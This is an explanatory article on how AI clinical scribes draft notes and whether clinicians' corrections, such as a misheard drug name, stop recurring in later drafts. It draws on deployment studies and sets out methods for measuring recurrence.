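# Do AI-generated clinical notes stop repeating errors that clinicians have corrected?

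## How an AI scribe drafts a note and where a correction can go

An AI scribe is software that records a clinical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts a clinical note with a language model. The clinician reads and edits the draft, then signs the final note into the patient's record. Vendors and researchers also call these tools ambient scribes, digital scribes or ambient voice technology. Unlike older dictation software, which typed out what a clinician dictated, an AI scribe composes the note from the ordinary conversation between clinician and patient. Clinics adopt the tools mostly to reduce the time spent on documentation.

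The drafts contain enough errors that editing them matters. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how the technology works, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error. In another, the drafts omitted or misstated 26.3% of the key clinical elements that the researchers checked, averaged across products. A correction here means a clinician's edit that repairs an error or omission, not a change of style. If a clinician corrects a drug name in one draft, whether the same mistake appears in a later one depends on how the software produced it and on what, if anything, returns the edited text to the software.

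### One visit, from sound to signature

In an invented visit, a woman with type 2 diabetes comes in with her husband. She injects Ozempic once a week, her husband mentions his own kidney transplant, and the clinician tells her that the numbness in her foot is possibly diabetic neuropathy.

A phone on the desk picks up the voices and converts them to numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second. Each later stage works only from what the previous stage produced, as Kuhn explains. If the patient points to her left foot and nobody says which foot it is, the side is missing from everything that follows. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a commercial scribe called Abridge. Many had learned to say such details aloud. Software that records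 only sound cannot learn from a correction to fill this kind of gap, because it won't pick up the next gesture either.

The next step is transcription, in which automatic speech recognition converts the numbers into the sequence of words that best fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data. This step is prone to errors with drug names. The venture firm Amplify Partners (2025), introducing an interview with an Abridge executive, gives the example of a general speech model that turns "Ozempic" into "Olympic". We will assume the same error happens here.

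*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) measured how much worse openly available speech models do on medical terms than on words overall. It used the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. On recordings full of real drug names, the general-purpose models' error rates on medical terms were 7.8 to 10.3 percentage points above their overall rates. On mock primary-care consultations, the gap was 4.2 to 5.0 points. These were small models in a plain configuration, and a commercial scribe may do much better overall, so the gap is more informative than the error rates themselves.

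Errors can also cluster on particular names. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) found 46 errors in 2,160 items recorded by a scribe that used video as well as sound. Eight were wrong drug names, and three of those involved the blood-pressure drug lercanidipine.

The software also has to work out who is speaking. It groups speech by voice and gives each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it attributes a husband's sentence about his kidney transplant to the patient, the note will say the patient had the transplant, even though the words were transcribed correctly. Clinicians in Guo and colleagues' interviews reported this mistake with a spouse's transplant. They also reported that a chemotherapy discussion entered the wrong patient's note because a nurse had come into the room to ask about someone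 else.

Then the language model drafts the note. It receives the transcript and instructions about format, predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it to the draft and repeats until the note is complete. At this step, the model can leave out information or the clinician's uncertainty, so that "possibly diabetic neuropathy" becomes "diabetic neuropathy". One of the interviewed clinicians said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive".

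Drafting can also hide an error in the transcript. If the transcript says "Olympic" but the surrounding text mentions diabetes and a weekly injection, the model may well write "Ozempic" because it is a far more likely continuation. With less talk around the drug, the error may carry over into the note. One interviewee complained that the scribe recognised the same drug inconsistently from one mention to the next. A transcription error like this can disappear and return without anyone correcting it, which matters when judging whether a correction worked.

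Finally, the clinician edits and signs the note. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes from two commercial scribes and divided the changes into 713 units, 27.3% of which involved medication details. One clinician replaced "Keppra one pump" with "Keppra 500 mg" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug), and another changed "due to" to "likely due to". The researchers had both texts but no audio, so they could not tell why a clinician had made a given change. The edited text also doesn't show which step failed. "One pump" could have come from the speech recogniser, the language model or something a person in the room said. This matters because teaching the speech recogniser a spelling does nothing about a transplant recorded in the wrong patient's history.

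### Why editing a draft leaves the model as it was

A language model consists largely of weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine which text it predicts will follow a given text. In training, the developer runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights to bring its predictions closer to the examples. In ordinary use, such as when the scribe drafts a note, the computer calculates with the weights but doesn't change them.

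The other ingredient is the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one task. For a scribe that is the instructions, the transcript and any stored notes on the user. Leaving aside the randomness that many systems add when they choose words, a draft $d$ is a function of the weights $w$ and the context $c$:

$$d = f_w(c)$$

A correction can therefore change what the language model writes next time only by changing $w$ or $c$. The same reasoning applies to the speech recogniser, which has its own weights and inputs. A program could also replace words in the draft afterwards. When a clinician types "Ozempic" over "Olympic", the run that produced the draft is already over, and the edit does none of these things.

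Changing $w$ after the original training requires fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Scribe makers rely on it to different degrees. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) describes Note Buddy, a tool built by a hospital in Singapore that sends mixed-language transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning. With this design, any clinic-specific information has to be included in the context. Abridge, by contrast, trained its speech models on clinical audio and tuned its language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which people's judgments of the output guide changes to the weights (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation*, 2025). Clinical reviewers supplied those judgments as a separate activity from clinicians correcting notes between appointments.

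The scribe's vendor may not have the corrected text. *For the record*, a review for dentists (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes integration with the health record as currently limited, with clinicians usually copying and pasting notes across. If a clinician edits the note after pasting it, the correction is made in a system the vendor does not run, and someone has to build a way to send it back.

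### Four places a correction can go

The table sets out what follows, for later drafts, from each place a correction can end up. Real products can combine them.

| Where the correction goes | Whose drafts could change | Earliest effect | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signed note only | Nobody's, unless the scribe draws on the chart; then that patient's | That patient's next visit | A medication list or older note that still has the error |
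| A setting, template or dictionary entry | The clinician's own, or a whole site's | The next recording | Deletion, a conflicting site entry, a vendor update, a change of product |
| A stored correction, supplied again in later contexts | Usually those of the clinician who made the edit | The next visit after the system saves it | Deletion, a failure to retrieve it, a new model that responds differently to it |
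| Data for training a later model | Those of everyone who receives that model | The model's release | Filtering before training, or a later model trained without it |

If "Ozempic" goes only into the signed note, the record is right, which is the main purpose of the edit, but the scribe is as likely as before to write "Olympic" for the next patient on the drug. O'Kane and colleagues note that some scribes may give the language model material from the health record. The corrected name could then be in the model's context when this same woman returns, though that would not help other patients. Guo and colleagues wrote in their study of edits that most scribes do not directly access the chart, so this probably applies to only a minority of tools.

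**A setting or dictionary entry.** The clinician can instead add a dictionary entry, which takes half a minute. In the *Personal Dictionary* of Commure's scribe, the user types the misrecognised word on the left and the correct spelling on the right, and the software applies the correction to future recordings. Commure suggests using it for medication names, among other things. An administrator can make entries for a whole site, and these override personal ones. Commure says that dictionary changes do not alter existing notes.

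Software can use such an entry in more than one way. The crudest is to replace every "Olympic" with "Ozempic" after transcription, which fails when the recogniser mishears "Ozempic" as some other word and introduces an error when someone really did say "Olympic". Another is to give the speech recogniser a list of words to expect. *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026) tested that approach on speech from outside medicine, and every system tested recognised the listed words better with the list than without it. Errors across all words changed less consistently, and they rose for OpenAI's system. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) combines replacement with a word list to handle words whose sound and spelling diverge. When a user corrects a word, the program adds the wrong form to the list and links it to the right one. The recogniser then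 mostly produces the listed wrong form, which the program replaces with the correct word.

Templates act on the drafting step. A clinician could add an instruction to keep every spoken "possibly", and the model would receive it with each transcript. This would make the model more likely to keep the word but would not guarantee it. For *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) gathered accounts of AI scribes from Reddit forums for clinicians. One contributor wrote that a product's templates included prompts against invented content, but that it still occurred occasionally. Another reported finding a scribe unusable after the vendor changed its formatting. The researchers could not verify these posts. The second concerns layout rather than drug names, but it shows how a vendor's changes can disrupt a user's setup.

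**A stored correction** requires nothing from the clinician beyond the edit. The system compares the draft with the final note, detects that "Olympic" was changed to "Ozempic", and saves either the example or a rule drawn from it, perhaps "this clinician prescribes Ozempic; 'Olympic' in a list of medicines is probably an error". At a later visit, it retrieves the entry and adds it to the language model's context. The model's weights don't change and the transcript may still read "Olympic", but the entry can lead the model to write "Ozempic". This can fail if the system saves too broad a rule or misses the entry when it is needed, or if the model doesn't follow it. Guo and colleagues concluded from their interviews that scribes should support "controlled learning from prior edits", and a store of corrections that a clinician could inspect and prune is one way to build that.

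**Training data.** A vendor can collect drafts and final notes from many clinicians and fine-tune a later model on them. This is the slowest route for a correction, but it reaches the most clinicians and can help those who never made the correction themselves. However, not all edits are suitable for training. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits from a deployed AI scribe and estimated that over 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one ungrounded edit. Such an edit adds or changes clinical content without support in the information given to the model, such as a laboratory result that nobody mentioned during the visit. Training on these edits risks teaching a model to invent results, so Jeong and colleagues filter them out first, along with personal edits that reflect one clinician's preference.

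"Ozempic" is hard to classify under that scheme. If the transcript has "Olympic", the language model never received the right name, and the edit counts as grounded only if the talk of diabetes and weekly injections is enough support. The recording supports the correction much better, but using it would mean retraining the speech recogniser, which requires the vendor to have kept the audio. Retention varies by product, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion is sensible for privacy, but it can remove the evidence needed for a lasting fix.

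Suppose that, some months after the clinician's edit, the scribe transcribes "Ozempic" correctly every time. The dictionary entry may be the cause, but so may an update unrelated to this clinician. Abridge claims, on its own figures, that improvements to its system cut transcription errors on new medications by 83%. The drug may also have come up less often. Dividing the number of times an error returns by the number of visits in which it could have returned accounts for how often the drug comes up. Separating the correction's effect from the update's requires a comparison with what would have happened without the correction. A clinician would want to know whether a corrected error returns less often, whether the correction is the reason, and how long the improvement lasts.

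## What a lasting correction requires and how to measure it

Suppose the clinician hopes that changing "Olympic" to "Ozempic" will protect the next patient on the drug as well as this one. Six things then have to happen, in this order:

1. The clinician notices the error.
2. The scribe's software captures the edit.
3. The software, or a person at the vendor, infers the right reason for the edit.
4. The correction reaches the next draft in which the error could occur.
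5. The model follows it there.
6. It keeps working after the vendor updates the software.

Some ways to make a correction last take fewer steps. For example, a clinician who adds a dictionary entry by hand has already stated what was wrong, so nobody needs to infer it.

### Where corrections get lost

Clinicians miss many errors, and software can't learn from corrections they don't make. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that clinicians checking AI-written medical summaries spotted 50.4% of the omissions unaided. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3% when software marked the source sentences that the summary had probably left out.

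AI-drafted replies to patients show the same problem. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reports. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study from Biro's group in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

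One reader can also miss an error that another catches. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

Corrections can also be lost because the scribe does not record them. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) started from 376,596 notes at a healthcare provider in Sweden, and the scribe had recorded no edits in 138,196 of them. Conversations with users suggested that clinicians had accepted some of these drafts unchanged, edited others after moving them into the health record, and abandoned the rest. The researchers could not tell how many drafts were in each group. The scribe's editing log did not include any corrections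 made in the health record.

A saved edit records what changed but not why. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 scribe users reported finding errors in 10–30% of their notes, while 41% reported correcting nearly all of their notes. If those answers are roughly right, many edits don't fix errors. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to sort edits by type and compared its labels with those of expert clinicians. The two agreed on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases, and on whether the model's inputs supported it in 78% of cases for one set of drafts. They agreed on whether an edit reflected a general standard or one clinician's preference in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous on just 16 of those 25. These were simulated edits to hospital summaries, so the rates for a working scribe could differ. If a clinician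 changed "Olympic" to "Ozempic" and the system misread that as a preference for brand names, it would store a rule about brand names and keep writing "Olympic".

### How the losses multiply

The chance that a correction gets through the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_6$$

Here each $p_i$ is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If each step has a 90% chance, four steps all succeed about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.656$), and six about 53% of the time. If the clinician notices only half the errors and the three other steps each have a 90% chance, all four succeed about 36% of the time.

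These calculations assume that the steps are independent, which matters when the rates come from separate studies. An unfamiliar drug name, for example, may be both easy to overlook and hard for the software to match later. If the same corrections fail at several steps, fewer are lost overall than multiplying the rates would give. With four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the share of corrections that get through all four could be anywhere from 60%, if every failure affects a different correction, to 90%, if the same corrections fail at every step.

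Repeating a correction helps only if the failures are partly random. If each attempt had a 66% chance of success, two independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. A clinician who always edits after pasting the note elsewhere gets no benefit from repetition, because every correction is lost at the same point.

### Some errors are easier to learn from than others

The easiest case is a term with one correct spelling for every patient, such as the drug name lercanidipine. The software can apply the correction without judgement unless the wrong form is also a word people say, such as "Olympic". A text search can also find most of the relevant later visits.

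When a clinician changes "due to" to "likely due to", the system needs to learn a general rule about expressing uncertainty, because the next patient's uncertainty will be worded differently. It may also have few good examples to learn from. Fox and colleagues audited the clinician-written notes in two public datasets and found that some also turned doubt into certainty, such as by recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. A system can also hedge a diagnosis that the clinician stated firmly. If corrections do reduce these errors, the improvement will most likely be partial.

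Copying the clinician's words can be dangerous when the correction supplies a missing negative finding. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One note recorded a prescription but left out the patient's allergy status, although the clinician had asked and the patient had answered. A clinician would correct this by typing something like "no known allergies". If the system learns to add that phrase to every note, it will eventually add it for a patient who has an allergy. It should instead learn to record the patient's answer when there is one. The audit also includes the opposite error, a note that recorded a definite aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible.

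The software can learn almost nothing from a fact that nobody said aloud. If the clinician makes an ungrounded edit, such as adding a blood pressure from a screen, the next patient's reading will be different and will also go unspoken. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) labels each claim in the clinician's note according to whether the transcript supports it. When a draft omits claims, only the supported ones count as failures of the model. The software could still learn to leave a visible gap where information is missing. In one consultation where the patient's name was inaudible, a scribe in Fox and colleagues' audit called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Storing the patient's real name as the replacement for "Gemzar" would not help with other patients and could introduce errors into their notes.

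### Counting returns

If each visit in which a corrected error could return counts as an opportunity, the recurrence rate is:

$$R = \frac{\text{returns}}{\text{opportunities}}$$

For "Ozempic", an opportunity is a later visit in which someone says the drug's name. For the allergy omission, it is a later visit in which the patient answers the allergy question. The same fraction for the period before the correction gives a baseline. Lasting adherence means that the fraction falls because of the correction and stays low across later visits and software updates.

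Counting errors requires comparing the drafts with the recordings, because edits show only the errors that someone caught. It also requires a fixed rule for when two errors are the same. Fox and colleagues' audit verified 618 findings, which became roughly 265 distinct errors after a model grouped those that a single correction would resolve.

The reviewers' strictness matters even more. The audit used AI models to check candidate errors, and clinicians reviewed samples of the results. Given the same candidates and evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% as errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. If reviewers relaxed their standard halfway through a study of corrections, the change could outweigh any effect of the corrections.

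Automated counting is especially weak on omissions. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of notes, one intact and one flawed, and checked whether the flawed note scored lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the judges scored 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was added or altered text and 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Researchers studying recurrence already know which fact to look for, and checking whether a note records the answer about allergies, for example, is much easier than checking whether anything is missing. People would still need to check a sample of the results.

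### Why fewer edits do not prove fewer errors

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI scribe makes 30 errors a month. In January, clinicians catch 90% of them and make 27 corrections. By June, they catch 60% and make 18. The drafts are as bad as before, but corrections have fallen by a third, so a chart of edits would make the scribe appear to be learning. Meanwhile, the number of errors that reach the signed record has risen from 3 to 12 a month.

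Growing trust could produce that pattern. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that clinicians may review notes less carefully as they come to rely on scribes, Healthcare Dive reports. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who regularly used generative AI for documentation. These users reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less (a rank correlation of −0.31). Most used ChatGPT for letters and summaries. Because the survey took place only once, it supports the link between trust and checking but doesn't show that anyone's checking declined over time.

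The number of edits can also fall because clinicians change how they speak, stop correcting style, or start editing in the health record instead. A vendor update or a period when fewer patients take the drug would lower it too.

Steady editing time doesn't prove that a scribe failed to learn from corrections, either. Sanmark and colleagues found a median editing time of 84.0 seconds per edited note in clinicians' first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The scribe may have learned nothing from the edits, or errors may have fallen while clinicians spent the saved time on wording. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they did not separate necessary corrections from matters of taste.

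### What a comparison group adds

Researchers can separate the effect of a correction from that of a vendor update by comparing clinicians who made the correction with clinicians who received the same update but did not make it. The figures below come from an invented example in which reviewers counted the errors in both groups' drafts.

| Group | Error rate before | Error rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
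| Clinicians who correct the error | 12 of 40 opportunities (30%) | 9 of 60 opportunities (15%) | 15 points |
| Clinicians who do not | 30% | 18% | 12 points |

Among clinicians who made corrections, the number of errors fell only from 12 to 9, but the error rate halved because there were more opportunities for error. The rate also fell by most of that amount among clinicians who corrected nothing. Subtracting their decrease from the decrease among those who made corrections leaves 3 percentage points attributable to the correction.

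Even those 3 points can be credited to the corrections only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally. That could easily be false, because clinicians who correct diligently may also speak more clearly or see different patients. The sample is also small. If each opportunity is independent, the 95% interval for the correcting group's 15-point fall runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 32. The uncertainty around the remaining 3 points is wider still, so these data could not show whether the corrections helped.

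### Errors that vanish by chance

Healthcare Dive reports that an AI scribe given the same visit twice will produce different notes. Suppose an error appears in 30% of a scribe's drafts from one recording. If a clinician corrects the error and runs the recording again, there is a 70% chance of a clean draft even if the correction had no effect. Many corrections will seem to work for this reason. Comparing 20 drafts of the recording from before the correction with 20 from after it would be a much better check.

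A long clean run is more persuasive but leaves more room for doubt than it seems to. If the true recurrence rate is $p$, the chance of no returns in $n$ independent opportunities is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an error that doesn't recur in 30 opportunities could still have a true recurrence rate as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 opportunities without a recurrence. A clinician who mentions the drug twice a week would need 15 weeks to reach 30 and almost three years to reach 300, and the vendor may well change the model in that time.

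### A randomised test

A study can randomize how the software uses corrections without asking clinicians to leave errors in patients' records, which would be unethical. Clinicians would correct every error they see, and the study's computer would randomly assign each eligible correction either to normal use, in which the scribe applies it to later drafts, or to a holding file, in which it has no effect on them. Each clinician would then have corrections of both kinds, so their trust, speech and mix of patients would affect both about equally, as would any software update.

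In this design, a correction in use might also improve how the system handles errors whose corrections are on hold, which would lead the study to understate the benefit. Assigning each clinician to a single condition would largely avoid this problem but would require recruiting many more clinicians. If the system learns by retraining, the vendor would have to train two models that differ only in whether the training data included the corrections, then randomly assign visits to them.

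The researchers would define in advance which errors are eligible and what counts as an opportunity to repeat them. With patients' consent, they would keep the recordings and save each draft before anyone edits it. Reviewers who don't know which corrections were in use would compare the drafts with the recordings using one written standard. They would also check for new errors introduced by the corrections, such as a draft that records a patient's trip to the Olympic Games as a prescription.

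The study would need about 120 opportunities in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recurrence rates of 30% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,400 to detect a difference between 18% and 15%. Both figures assume independent opportunities. Drafts for one clinician tend to resemble each other, so the study would need more than this. It should also run through at least one software update and report recurrence before and after it. That probably requires the vendor's help, because Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three products they audited.

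Outsiders could run a smaller test without the vendor. They would open two accounts on the same product, enter corrections in only one, and play recordings of the same acted consultations to both several times on the same day. Fox and colleagues have shown that replaying audio to commercial scribes is practical. Because the recordings would be identical, any consistent difference between the accounts would come from the corrections, and repeating the test each month would show whether the effect lasts. The test would not measure whether busy clinicians notice the errors, and it could not detect learning that reaches every account through a retrained model.

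## What editing records from scribes in use show

Many AI scribes log how clinicians change their drafts, and hospitals can compare a draft with the note the clinician signed. These records cover far more visits than a randomised trial could. Researchers have mostly used them to describe how much clinicians edit, but one large Swedish study also compares users' early notes with their later ones.

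### Early and later use in Sweden

Sanmark and colleagues studied a scribe made by the Stockholm company Tandem Health and used by Capio Ramsay Santé, a large healthcare provider. Their data cover 1,295 clinicians, two-thirds of them general practitioners, from April 2024 to October 2025. The researchers compared each clinician's first two months of notes with their later ones. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first period and 84.5 seconds in the second, and the share of notes with no recorded edits fell slightly, from 42.4% to 41.2%. That share should have risen if the scribe had been learning from its users.

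The study's headline figure of 236,153 notes excludes 138,196 with no recorded edits and 2,247 with editing times above three hours, which the researchers attributed mostly to notes left open. When they counted the unedited notes as taking zero seconds, the median editing time was 20 seconds early on and 22 seconds later, so it did not improve even with those notes included.

Two of the published figures are hard to reconcile with the rest. The unedited notes make up 36.7% of the 376,596 in the full dataset, but the article gives the proportion as about 42%. The overall median editing time is 93 seconds, which is higher than the median for either period, although the median of two pooled groups should fall between their separate medians. The article explains neither discrepancy. Perhaps the researchers calculated the period figures clinician by clinician, which would give an occasional user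 as much weight as a frequent one. The comparison between periods would still be fair, but 84 seconds would not be the typical time for a note.

At least one author is affiliated with Tandem Health, whose system supplied the editing data. The academic authors set the criteria for including notes, and Ville Vartiainen, who ran the statistics, had no tie to the company and was not paid for the work. The team registered its analysis plan only three weeks before data collection ended, so the plan was effectively retrospective for the editing data.

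### How much a flat line can rule out

If half of the editing time went on fixing recurring errors, and the scribe learned to avoid half of those errors, editing time would fall from 84 seconds to about 63. A fall that large would be obvious across so many notes, so the Swedish data are fair evidence against large gains from accumulated corrections, at least for this product.

The editing records show very little about whether any particular error stops recurring. If replacing "Olympic" with "Ozempic" takes three seconds and a clinician has to do it in one note out of ten, a permanent fix would save an average of 0.3 seconds per note. That is smaller than the half-second difference between the two medians, so the result could look much the same whether the correction worked every time or never.

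Small improvements are even harder to see because editing time was measured from a user's first change to the last, including any pauses. If a clinician fixes a word in the opening line, reads the whole note and then fixes another word in the plan, all of the reading time counts as editing. If the scribe stopped making an error somewhere in the middle, the recorded time would fall by only the few seconds spent typing the correction.

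Other changes could also have hidden a real improvement. Editing took roughly twice as long on a mobile device as on a desktop computer, and notes from telephone contacts took 55% less editing time than notes from in-person visits. The medians for the two periods are not adjusted for these differences, so a shift towards mobile editing could have offset the time saved by better drafts. The mix of users may have changed too. Only 517 of the 1,295 clinicians met the study's criteria for established users, which included three months of use and more than 100 notes. Clinicians who stopped using the scribe within two months contributed only to the early period.

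Sanmark and colleagues suggest that the flat editing time may mean the tool takes little practice to use. They also note that clinicians received about five hours of training, which may have made them proficient before measurement began. Both explanations are about clinicians learning to use the tool. Training could not have given the scribe corrections that its users had not yet made, so it doesn't explain why the drafts became no quicker to edit.

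A simpler explanation is that nobody designed this scribe to learn from individual edits. The article says that users can edit by typing, dictating or speaking instructions, but it doesn't describe any way for those edits to affect later drafts. The system also doesn't store audio, so the speech recogniser can't be retrained on the recordings behind corrected notes. If the scribe had no way to learn, its flat editing times are not evidence about products that can. Tandem's monthly audits of invented and omitted content would be more informative than editing times, but the article doesn't give their results.

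A second set of records comes from 14 emergency departments run by Inova Health System in Virginia, where clinicians could choose to use Abridge's scribe for each note. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and conventional notes by the same clinicians. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, but the median difference in editing time was only 0.17 minutes (95% interval: 1.00 minute less to 1.55 minutes more). The two results differ partly because the editing time for a conventional note excludes the initial typing.

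Comparing clinicians with themselves removes differences between fast and slow editors, which the Swedish and Californian averages include. But Kashiouris and colleagues compared two kinds of note rather than early drafts with later ones. Their main analysis over time measured how soon clinicians finished their notes and included only 205 AI-assisted notes from before the main rollout.

### How much clinicians change

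*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor calculated the percentage of words changed by dividing the number of additions, replacements and deletions by the length of the final note. Because of technical problems, the researchers received note-level results for only 960 notes. The median change was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

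The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. With differences that large, a hospital's average can change a great deal depending on who uses the scribe. If two physicians write equal numbers of notes, and one changes 2% of the words while the other changes 60%, their average is 31%. If the second physician stops using the scribe, the average drops to 2% even though the drafts are no better. Editing records can therefore show whether a scribe is learning only if they follow the same physicians throughout, and even then a drop in edits may only mean that the physicians are checking less.

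The physicians also rated 356 of the drafts for safety. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations (content the AI made up) in 11.5%. Another 9.3% misstated something people had discussed or attributed it to the wrong person. One of these listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

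These errors don't prove that physicians signed flawed drafts without editing them. About a third of the rated drafts lost points for an error, but physicians edited 85% of notes in the editing data, so they could have edited every flawed draft. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, around 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error intact. The true number may be lower, since physicians presumably leave good drafts alone. It could also be higher, because physicians were rating drafts of their own visits, and an error they failed to notice would be missing from both the ratings and the edits.

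Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, partly to detect changes in how carefully physicians review them. That is a sensible use of the data, and a sudden rise in unedited notes would be a reason to check some drafts against the recordings.

### What clinicians change, and what could carry over

At the University of California, Irvine, Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final notes in more detail and coded 200 notes by hand. Of the edited passages in those notes, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 25.9% diagnoses, 11.6% changes of terminology and 7.2% changes of style. A passage could fall into several categories, and the eight coders agreed only moderately.

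The most common edits therefore concern facts about one patient, which are the least likely to help with another patient. The examples below come from Guo and colleagues. The second column is an inference from the type of edit, since the researchers did not test whether any of these edits affected later drafts.

| Edit | Could it improve a later patient's draft? |
|---|---|
| "Lexapro" became "escitalopram", the drug's generic name | Yes, the replacement works for any patient, though it is a matter of preference |
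| Long paragraphs became a numbered plan | Yes, probably through a template |
| "No retinal or optic nerve disease" became "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease" | Partly, if the system learns how firmly this clinician words a finding |
| A hand surgeon added measurements for individual fingers | Only as a reminder to include them, because the values will differ |
| A hospital stay became an emergency department visit | Hardly, unless the scribe keeps confusing the two |

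An edit can look specific to one patient when the cause is general, as with a drug name that the speech recogniser gets wrong at every visit. Researchers can't tell a systematic fault from an isolated slip by comparing one draft with its final note. They need a series of notes from the same clinician, and Guo and colleagues had 200 notes from 73 clinicians, fewer than three each on average. They did not measure trends over time or check which version of a passage was correct. Their separate interviews are a better guide to why clinicians made changes.

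The larger Irvine analysis has enough data to follow individual clinicians. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians who used Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025, to measure how often clinicians replaced everyday language with medical terms. A program used a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of everyday and medical terms. It counted a replacement only if the clinician's edits removed the everyday term from a section entirely and added the matching medical term to a section that had lacked it.

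The study found 7,576 replacements in 5.8% of the sections. These accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Between draft and final note, medical terms fell by 29.1% and everyday terms by 28.1%. Clinicians were mostly shortening the notes, so a system looking for corrections would have to distinguish them from many cuts made for length.

Some clinicians would also teach such a system far more than others. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the terminology. Most made moderate changes. Another 28 changed so much that they were probably restructuring whole drafts. They supply plenty of edits, but it is difficult to tell which words were wrong when someone rewrites a whole paragraph. The program detected no change in terminology in the notes of another four, so learning from them would be nearly impossible.

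### Measuring recurrence with records like these

Irvine's health record keeps both the draft and the final text, which is enough for a basic recurrence study. A researcher could find the first time each clinician changed "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", then collect that clinician's later drafts that used either term. The proportion still using "high blood pressure" would be the recurrence rate. Because the rate is calculated from the drafts, it would remain accurate even if the clinician stopped making the change.

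This example would test whether a scribe picks up a preference, since "high blood pressure" isn't an error. The same method would work for errors that are recognisable in the text, such as "Olympic" in a list of medicines, but not for omissions, because a search of the drafts can't show what the patient said. The method would also need a comparison group.

The main obstacle is probably the small number of examples. Cho and colleagues found "high blood pressure" changed to "hypertension" in only 10 sections, and "afib" changed to "atrial fibrillation" in two. A useful study would have to combine many terms across many clinicians. The Swedish dataset is larger but could not support such a study, because the researchers received times and counts without the text of the notes.

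The records would be much more useful if they included the transcript. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, collecting the transcript, draft and final note for 248 visits at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne. Clinicians made 872 additions to the drafts. Using a language model, the researchers found the added information in the transcript for 722 of these (83%).

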